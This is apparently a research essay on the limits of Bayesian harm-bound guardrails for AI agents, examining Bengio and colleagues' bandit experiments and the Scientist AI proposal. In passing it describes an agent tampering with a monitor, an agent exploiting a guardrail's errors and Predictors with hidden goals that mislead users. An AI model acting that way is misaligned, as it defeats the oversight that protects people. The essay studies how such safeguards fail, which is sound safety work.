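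P(n | data) ≥ α × [P(1 | data) + … + P(n | data)],

where α is a threshold that the user chooses. This compares α with the last column of the table above. The bound is the highest harm probability in the set.

| α | Plausible set | Harm bound | Guaranteed chance that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.01 | none |
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 96% |

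The guarantee follows from Proposition 4.2. The sum in brackets is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one at every time step and for every possible action.

To set α, the user needs a lower bound on the prior probability of the true theory, whichever theory that is. The more theories the prior has to cover, the smaller α must be. The set can contain up to 1/α theories, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

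### Ten arms and 1,024 reward vectors

They tested the bounds on a bandit, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. There were ten arms, each with a random subset of ten features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and each reward was this average plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The agent knew each arm's features but not the vector. Its prior gave all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible vectors the same probability, and it updated this belief after every reward.

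The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold to the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1. The arms with the highest rewards were therefore also the most dangerous, which was meant to resemble a conflict between profit and safety.

| Average reward of the arm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
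| Chance of an explosion per pull | 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 45% | 81% |

The agent chose arms at random but favoured those with a higher expected reward. An arm with an expected reward 2 higher than another's was 2.7 times as likely to be picked. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls.

Before each pull, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated probability of harm was above a limit C. If it removed all ten, the episode ended. The four guardrails differed only in the estimate they used:

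- the harm under the cautious theory of Proposition 3.3;
- the highest harm in the plausible set of Proposition 4.5;
- the posterior predictive probability, which averages over all the vectors;
- the harm under the true vector, a "cheating" guardrail that serves as a reference.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and several values of C. With the cheating guardrail, almost no episodes ended in an explosion when C was small, but many did at C = 0.1. Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a long sequence. They calculate that 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each would end in an explosion 93 per cent of the time. The riskiest arm that the cheating guardrail would allow at C = 0.1 has a risk of about 2 per cent per pull, which still adds up to 35 per cent over 25 pulls.

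The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at small C and frequent deaths at larger C, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. The results for the Proposition 4.5 guardrail depended strongly on α. With α near 1, it rarely rejected an arm and deaths were common. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the explosions came so early that the reward fell again. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so deaths and rewards were both low. With intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α.

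The first pull shows why a low α is so restrictive. Before any data, all 1,024 vectors are equally probable, and a low α keeps them all. In one of them every feature pays, so an arm with three features might have an average reward of 3 and a 13 per cent risk. At C = 0.1 the guardrail therefore allows only arms with two features or fewer. In 57 per cent of episodes no arm qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent has learned anything. The averaging guardrail allows arms with up to four features and stops fewer than 1 per cent of episodes at this point. Proposition 3.3 has the same problem, because when all posteriors are equal its cautious theory is the one that predicts the most harm.

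A larger α avoids this but gives up the guarantee. The bound is guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is positive only if α is below about 0.001. With α = 0.1, the set starts with ten vectors, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and has about a 1 per cent chance of including the true one. The guardrail can still work reasonably well, because many wrong vectors predict a similar risk for a given arm.

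In a separate test, an agent picked arms uniformly and never stopped early. When α was large, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of these successes came from fairly safe arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The average success rate was high despite these failures on dangerous arms, much as average interval coverage can be high despite failures on a rare hypothesis.

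### What the bound needs from an approximate posterior

None of these experiments tests an approximate posterior. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's blog post about the paper, describes them as toy settings where the Bayesian calculations are exact. There are only 1,024 vectors, so a computer can calculate each likelihood and add them up. The guardrails' mistakes therefore came from their decision rules and from limited data.

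Now suppose that the guardrail has only an approximation q. It ranks the theories by q and uses q in place of the posterior in the rule for the plausible set. Since q also sums to at most 1, the true theory is in the set whenever

q(true theory) ≥ α.

This is enough for the bound to hold, however inaccurate q is elsewhere. It isn't necessary, since the top-ranked theory is always in the set, but a user who doesn't know which theory is true can't rely on the true theory being ranked first.

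The guarantee can be recovered if q gives the true theory at least a fraction c of its posterior probability at every step. By Proposition 4.2, q then gives the true theory at least cδ times its prior probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, so any α below that value works. For the bandit with δ = 0.05, the true vector's posterior probability may fall as low as 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

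| Probability under q, compared with the posterior | α must be below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.00005 |
| 10 times too low | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 times too low | 0.000000005 |
| Zero | no positive α works |

The ratio of q to p has to stay above a lower limit only at the true theory. Because the user does not know which theory that is, q has to meet the limit at every theory that might be true. Lowering α can compensate for a known shortfall, but it also admits more theories to the set and makes the guardrail more cautious.

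Such a failure barely raises the reverse KL, since dropping a theory with a posterior of 0.00005 adds only 0.00005 nats. A reverse KL below 0.0000075 nats would rule the failure out, because q would then have to give this theory at least half of its posterior probability. But misplacing the mean of one Gaussian unknown by 0.004 standard deviations would be enough to exceed that limit. In a model with many unknowns, nobody could expect to train q so precisely, or to measure the divergence well enough to confirm it.

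Sampling is no easier, because even with exact posterior samples an analyst would need about 61,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the theory at least once. If the draws came from an approximation q that gives the theory a tenth of its posterior probability, they would need about 610,000.

Drawing a theory once can be enough if the analyst uses the draws only to find theories. Suppose the analyst lists every distinct theory found, computes each one's prior times likelihood, and divides by the total for the list. This total leaves out the theories that were not found, so each listed theory gets at least its true posterior probability. If the true theory is on the list, the bound works as well as it would with the exact posterior. If it is missing, its probability under q is zero. The guardrail therefore depends on finding the true theory, which involves all the difficulties of finding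 a missed peak.

### Dropped and spurious theories

If q drops the true theory, the bound can be too low. Adding a spurious theory seems only able to raise the maximum, which would mean that only dropped theories matter for safety. The four-theory example partly supports this conclusion. The table uses α = 0.01 throughout, and in each row the other theories share the remaining probability in the original proportions.

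| Approximate posterior | Averaged harm | Highest harm in the plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| D dropped | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| Spurious theory with certain harm gets 2% | 0.074 | 1.00 |
| Spurious theory with no harm gets 60% | 0.022 | 0.20 |

Dropping D lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.2. If D is true, a guardrail with a limit of 0.25 will then allow an action that has a 0.9 probability of causing harm. The bound would still hold without D if another theory in the set predicted at least as much harm.

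In the last row, q keeps every theory but gives D a probability of 0.008, which is below the 0.01 that D needs to stay in the set. A spurious theory therefore lowers the bound as much as dropping D did. D's posterior is twice the threshold, so spurious theories ranked above it must take more than half the probability to push it out. If a true theory has a posterior of 0.00005 and α is 0.00004, a share of about 20 per cent is enough.

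Mass-covering fits can easily misplace that much. In Minka's example of two yes-or-no unknowns that always agree, the factorized forward-KL fit puts 3/8 of its probability on impossible outcomes. With ten independent pairs like this, it puts 99 per cent on impossible outcomes. The fit gives each possible outcome the square of its posterior probability, so one with a posterior of 0.6 per cent gets 0.004 per cent. With α = 0.001, the exact posterior would keep that outcome in the plausible set but the forward-KL fit would exclude it, so choosing forward KL for safety does not ensure that q meets the lower limit.

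Spurious theories can also make the agent overcautious. A theory can block an action if it predicts enough harm and has a high enough share of q to enter the set. With α = 0.00004, about 0.004 per cent of the probability can raise the harm estimate from nearly 0 to 1. If q spreads its probability over many unsupported theories, then for almost any action, there may be one that blocks it. With a low α, the agent in the bandit was overcautious even with an exact posterior. Most of its episodes ended at once, so it would have been of little use. Its users might well respond by raising α or C, or by switching the guardrail off.

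Adding a spurious theory usually raises the estimate, while dropping a theory can remove the only one that predicts enough harm. But dropping a fairly harmless theory can also raise the estimate, because the remaining theories' shares grow. With α = 0.03, for example, the exact posterior keeps A, B and C and gives a bound of 0.20, but dropping A brings D into the set and raises the bound to 0.90. Widening q alone does not make the bound safe.

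### Averaging instead of taking the worst case

The averaged column in the table changes much less than the worst-case one. Every harm probability lies between 0 and 1, so moving probability from one theory to another changes the average by at most the amount moved:

|average under q − average under p| ≤ ½ Σ |q(τ) − p(τ)|,

where the sum runs over all theories τ. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, or the share of probability that q has misplaced. Dropping D misplaces 0.02 and changes the average by 0.017. Dropping a theory with a posterior of 0.00005 can't change it by more than 0.00005. The posterior predictive guardrail therefore tolerates small errors in q that could completely change the estimate of a worst-case guardrail.

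The averaged risk can be far below the true risk in a particular world. If the true theory is drawn with the probabilities in the prior, actions with an averaged risk of 1 per cent cause harm 1 per cent of the time. The bandit met this condition, because the experimenters drew the hidden vector uniformly and the agent's prior was uniform. Under the exact posterior, a limit of C = 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of an explosion in 25 pulls below 22 per cent. But in the world where D is true, an average of 0.055 would let through an action with a 90 per cent risk.

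The average can also bound the true theory's harm, but this leaves almost no tolerance for error in q. The true theory contributes its posterior times its harm to the average, so its harm is at most the average divided by its posterior. To guarantee a true risk below 0.1 in the bandit with δ = 0.05, the average would have to be below 0.1 × 0.00005, or 0.000005, and the misplaced probability would have to be even smaller. If q is accurate only on average, no choice of guardrail can give a guarantee for every theory.

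*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a later guardrail on the predictor's own estimate of harm instead of a maximum over theories. With such a guardrail, how much an error matters depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose shutting down a reactor unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and a meltdown does 1,000. The operator should shut the reactor down whenever the chance of a meltdown exceeds 0.1 per cent, so misplacing 0.2 per cent of the probability can reverse the decision.

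Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, illustrate this with a reactor whose temperature has a two-peaked posterior, with the smaller peak in the meltdown range. They fitted one Gaussian by variational inference and another by expectation propagation, and both led to the wrong decision to leave the reactor on. Their own method adds the utility of the chosen action as an extra factor in expectation propagation, so that q is more accurate where the decision depends on it. This fit described the posterior poorly but led to the right decision.

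A variational method that also took utility into account still left the reactor on. One possible reason is that leaving it on has zero utility in a meltdown, so weighting the posterior by that action's utility removes the very peak that should have changed the decision. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019), which also fits q with the decision in mind, notes that standard approximations have no guarantee of accuracy in the regions that matter most for a decision. The paper describes its approach as fine-tuning the approximation, so it does not claim to find a peak that q has missed.

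### Duplicates, and theories that the prior excludes

The plausible set excludes theories whose posterior probability is below a cut-off, so duplicate theories, like interchangeable network weights, can weaken the bound. If D is listed as ten equivalent theories, each with a posterior of 0.002, none of them qualifies at α = 0.01, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while an averaged estimate stays the same.

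Proposition 4.5 remains correct because it refers to the prior of a single entry on the list. If the list contains ten copies of that entry, α has to be ten times smaller. Bengio and colleagues allow for duplicates here but not in Proposition 3.3, and note that duplicates occur in the bandit. For example, if two features appear on exactly the same arms, it is impossible to tell from the rewards which of the two affects the reward. In about 5 per cent of episodes, two features match in this way or a feature is absent from every arm.

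Merging the copies solves the problem if they predict the same harm as well as the same data. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ on harm. One counts all harm that has occurred, and the other counts only harm that the monitoring system has recorded. While the monitor works, both predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. If the agent tampers with the monitor, only the first theory counts the unrecorded harm. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, and if tampering itself is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block it before it happens.

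An approximate posterior might keep only the second theory. Its predictions of past data would be just as good, so no test on held-out data would show that the first theory was missing. To find out, the analyst would have to compare the two theories' predictions for actions that nobody has taken yet.

Dropping a theory during training affects the guardrail in the same way as excluding it from the prior. If q gives a theory zero probability and is otherwise exact, it equals the posterior from a prior without that theory. All the harm bounds assume that the true theory has a positive prior, and this assumption fails if the dropped theory is the true one.

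More data may not reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The log odds between them follow a random walk that never converges. If each theory gives its favoured side a 75 per cent chance, then 10 more heads than tails, a typical gap after 100 tosses, gives posterior odds of about 59,000 to 1 for the heads theory, even though both theories are wrong.

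If the prior still includes the dropped theory, refitting from the beginning might recover it. But if a system updates q step by step, using yesterday's q as today's prior, the theory's probability stays at zero because zero times any likelihood is zero. The guarantee in Proposition 4.5 covers all time steps, so dropping the theory once is enough to void the guarantee from then on.

### The unsolved part

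Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems. They ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's dangerous errors, but do not propose a correction. Related problems on their list are how to estimate the posterior, how to find a cautious theory quickly enough at run time, and how to limit overcaution. They suggest amortized inference for the first two, and also sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature for finding the cautious theory. A co-author who introduced the paper in an online post, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, agrees that obtaining an accurate Bayesian posterior is the hard part.

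Bengio is optimistic that more computing power would help, because estimators can converge to the true posterior as computation grows, even with a fixed data set. But extra computation does little to recover a dropped theory if the training samples still come from q.

Another open problem for Bengio and colleagues is that the agent choosing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's risk estimate. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Errors caused by a dropped theory are not independent. The guardrail may pass every action that is dangerous only under that theory, and an agent that has found one such action could find others like it.

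## What the Scientist AI proposal needs from its posterior

The guardrails in the bandit experiments used an exact posterior, whereas the proposed Scientist AI would learn to approximate a posterior over theories of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents. LawZero, an organization that works on safe AI, is developing it.

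The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over the theories and weighted by their posterior probabilities. The prior favours short theories, because each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior probability.

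Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system escapes human control only if it combines intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and aims to remove the goals. The system also keeps no memory between queries.

The system could also serve as a guardrail for agents. It would block an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold, or if the action would be harmful under any plausible reading of the safety rules. The second test, like the worst-case harm bound, needs an approximate posterior that keeps every theory that might be true.

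### What the objective rewards and what training finds

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues make two statements about coverage that seem to conflict. Describing the safety advantages of the Bayesian approach, they write that the training objective pushes the generator "to cover all the plausible hypotheses", whereas maximum likelihood training can settle on one of several equally good explanations. Later they concede that the generator may miss a mode it has never visited, and that only trying every possible theory would guarantee finding all the modes. They compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

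Both statements can be true, because the first describes the optimum of the objective and the second describes a finite training run. The proposed objectives include GFlowNet objectives, and the measured loss on these can reach zero even when the learned posterior is missing a theory that training never visited.

Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the optimum, but progress in finding undiscovered theories could be slow. A generator that just drew theories from the prior would need about a trillion draws on average to find a particular 40-bit theory, and doubling the computing power would let it find theories one bit longer in the same time. A trained generator should do much better because it can use patterns in the theories it has found to search for others, though these patterns help least when the missing theory is unlike all the others.

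The system can also assign almost no probability to a theory it has already found. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate some likelihoods, and note that it will tend to underestimate them for theories whose predictions require a lot of computation. They see this as useful for large molecules, where the system would favour a workable chemical theory over quantum equations it could not solve. But the same tendency could remove a correct theory of how an action causes harm. If the inference machine underestimates the probability of each of 100 observations by 10 per cent, its estimate of the theory's likelihood will be about 38,000 times too low. A theory that should share the posterior equally with one rival would then get about 0.003 per cent. Further exploration would not correct this, because the generator has already found the theory.

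### Three remedies and a rule for improbable queries

The most direct remedy in the 2025 proposal is to give the system all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses. It can then compute prior times likelihood for each, so it won't omit a theory just because the generator never produced it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee finding better theories.

A guardrail also needs hypotheses that are more specific than most scientific theories. Chemistry textbooks explain why a sealed vessel can burst, but not that the pressure gauge on a particular vessel reads low in cold weather. Harm may depend on a combination of facts. With 30 open questions and two rival theories for each, a list of 60 theories covers every individual answer, but the answers can be combined in more than a billion ways.

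The second remedy, active exploration, concentrates training where the current approximation is poor, as the adaptive teacher for GFlowNets does. But it can identify those regions only after training has sampled them.

Bengio and colleagues propose the third remedy, confidence intervals, for cases where the generator has found roughly the right theory but got its details wrong. The guardrail would then use a stricter threshold when the interval was wide. But the interval can stay narrow when the generator misses a theory entirely. In the earlier example with theories A to D, dropping D lowered the averaged harm from 0.055 to 0.038. Several networks that had all missed D might give estimates between 0.036 and 0.040. A guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would allow the action even if it used the top of that range, but would block it if it used the exact posterior.

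The proposal also lets the guardrail reject a query whose premise seems extremely improbable, because conditional probabilities are unreliable there. This rule could incidentally help when a theory is missing. If a query reports an observation that only the missing theory predicts, the remaining theories would give that observation a tiny probability, and the guardrail would reject the query. The rule would not help if the missing theory had so far predicted the same observations as the others and differed only about what the proposed action would do.

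### The Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the design further. Bengio and colleagues train the system that estimates probabilities, which they call the Predictor, on statements labelled by source. If an entry in a maintenance log says that a gauge is accurate, the data record only that the log contains that entry. Whether the gauge is accurate is a separate unknown that the Predictor has to infer.

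A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might matter for a query. The Predictor samples whether each statement is true, answers the query under those assumptions, and averages its answers over several rounds. It can also answer without the Explainer. A perfect Predictor would give the same answer either way, so Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation.

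Suppose an agent running a chemical plant wants to heat a vessel. The posterior probability that the gauge reads low is 2 per cent, and if it does, each heating step has a 5 per cent chance of rupturing the vessel. Otherwise heating adds no risk. The vessel has a 0.2 per cent chance of rupturing this winter even if the agent does nothing. One heating step therefore raises the probability of a rupture to 0.3 per cent.

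If the Explainer never generates the hypothesis that the gauge is wrong, the Predictor will output 0.2 per cent unless it accounts for that possibility on its own. Even if the Explainer does generate it, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of ten rounds of sampling will treat the gauge as faulty, in which case the answer will again be 0.2 per cent.

One requirement does improve coverage. When a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. If the query mentions the maintenance log, the Explainer must consider whether the gauge is accurate. But it doesn't have to consider this if nobody has made a claim about the gauge.

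In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division between a generator of hypotheses and a neutral estimator. They argue that the generator does not have to meet the same high safety standards, because the estimator can reject its misleading arguments. This works for bad hypotheses that the generator proposes, but the estimator cannot assess a hypothesis it never receives, so the generator still needs high coverage.

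### The case for accuracy

In *Safety from Honesty*, the exact posterior is the unique minimum of the training objective, but Bengio and colleagues do not specify that objective. They assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior's on all but a share of the queries it will receive that shrinks to zero. The rest of their case for accuracy depends on this assumption, which already rules out dropping any hypothesis whose absence would affect the answers to a lasting share of those queries.

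This assumption provably implies a property called epistemic caution. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor makes an error when it gives a probability within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior probability is more than ρ away from that extreme. Under epistemic caution, such errors become vanishingly rare among the queries received.

For low probabilities, an error can count under this definition only if the posterior probability is more than twice the Predictor's. In the gauge example, the posterior gives 0.3 per cent and the Predictor gives 0.2 per cent, so the error does not count for any ρ. The Predictor could satisfy the definition and still overlook the faulty gauge at every heating step.

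Bengio and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to the distribution of queries as a whole. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries.

### The safety bound

A separate argument covers Predictors that have not yet converged, mainly those that have developed hidden goals and mislead their users. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log[P/(1 − P)], by at least a set threshold. A Predictor is "dangerous" if, even with this guardrail, it raises the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a limit the designer chooses. This definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior.

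Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over bands. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, for example, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

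The difficult part is showing that C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that all favour the same outcome. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this a heuristic and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

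They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it does not directly select for the rare Predictors that would cause harm. This is a good argument against a Predictor learning to deceive its users to reach a goal, since it would have to find a complicated strategy without feedback on whether the strategy worked.

### One missing hypothesis, many low estimates

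A Predictor can make many errors in the same direction without any strategy. Suppose the agent at the chemical plant asks for approval before each of 200 heating steps. With the exact posterior, the first step raises the log-odds of a rupture by 0.41, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. A Predictor that has dropped the faulty-gauge hypothesis predicts no added risk, so the guardrail approves all 200 steps. If the gauge is faulty, the vessel will almost certainly rupture.

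Suppose 1 per cent of the Predictors in a loss band have dropped this hypothesis, and the rest block every step. Then 1 per cent of Predictors wrongly approve each step, as in the chatbot example. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 200 would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Here it is 1 per cent, because the same missing hypothesis causes every error.

The theorem still holds, but its bound can't be smaller than the true probability. If one training run in 100 produces such a Predictor, and it counts as dangerous under the designer's limit, C × R is at least 0.01. R may well be tiny, since a random network is unlikely to make exactly these errors. C would then have to be enormous, which the theorem allows because it requires only that C be finite.

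Bengio and colleagues' argument for a small C does not rule this out. A hypothesis can disappear because training never visits it, even without a reward for causing harm. Dropping it may also barely change the training loss. If the objective measures KL divergence, reporting 0.2 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent adds about 0.0002 nats to the loss on each heating query, before averaging over all the other queries.

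The assumption that would exclude a common cause is in the appendix, where Bengio and colleagues estimate how rare dangerous Predictors are. They count the independent errors that must occur together, and assume that Predictors with enough of them are exponentially rare within a band. In the simplest version, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a high-dimensional space. If 200 of 10,000 dimensions matter for harm, on average 2 per cent of the squared error falls in those 200. If danger requires 10 per cent, their formula limits the share of dangerous Predictors to about 10⁻¹⁸³.

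If the approximation drops a hypothesis, however, the 200 errors amount to one independent error. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors align with flat directions, along which a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on the loss. Dropping an unlikely hypothesis could be such a change, though nobody has measured this for a Scientist AI.

The designer's limit creates a further gap. Under the posterior, approving all 200 steps instead of doing nothing raises the chance of a rupture from 0.2 per cent to 2.2 per cent, an increase of 2.4 in the log-odds. With a limit of 1, the Predictor counts as dangerous and the theorem applies to it. With a limit of 3, it does not count as dangerous, even though a rupture is almost certain if the gauge is faulty.

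### The replies in the paper

Bengio and colleagues do not directly discuss how dropping a single hypothesis could lower many harm estimates. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their argument. The approvals at the plant are honest mistakes but follow a common pattern, so this exclusion does not clearly apply to them. Elsewhere they say their reasoning about rarity covers ordinary approximation errors as well as hidden goals.

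Their closest reply concerns a Predictor that systematically misunderstands statements. They accept that this would be dangerous if the misunderstandings all favoured the same harm, but argue that such a Predictor must be rare. They also expect it to contradict itself across paraphrases and logical consequences, which training would penalize. But a Predictor that treats the gauge as accurate in every answer need not contradict itself, because it could agree exactly with a posterior whose prior had excluded the fault.

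The proposal also requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, but training can't compare the Predictor's answers with the exact posterior, because nobody can compute it. If the training signal relies on the Explainer's hypotheses and the Explainer has missed the fault, the signal will contain the same error as the Predictor's answers.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior itself would be safe to deploy behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. A converged Predictor would recover the faulty-gauge hypothesis, but if training never recovers that hypothesis, the Predictor does not converge and the result does not apply.

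### Evidence from LawZero

None of the LawZero publications discussed here reports an experiment on hypothesis coverage. *Safety from Honesty* is theoretical and lists tests of epistemic caution and efficient approximation of the posterior as future work. Fornasiere and colleagues give a non-technical overview and say that LawZero is evaluating each component as it builds the system. The 2025 proposal notes that researchers have so far used GFlowNets only for domain-specific theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

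LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study. It tests whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect changes that researchers make to the models' internal activations. The models could often identify the altered sentence perfectly, but the study does not test whether a system finds all the plausible explanations of its data. The page omits *Safety from Honesty*, so it may not list all of LawZero's work.

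*Safety from Honesty* proposes testing the safety argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would show that R is not small, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

Researchers could apply this test to coverage by simulating plants in which a known share of gauges are faulty, which would let them compute the correct risks. They could then count the training runs that produce a Predictor that underestimates the risk of every heating step. If 2 runs in 200 did so, the estimated rate would be 1 per cent, far above the rate expected if the errors were independent.
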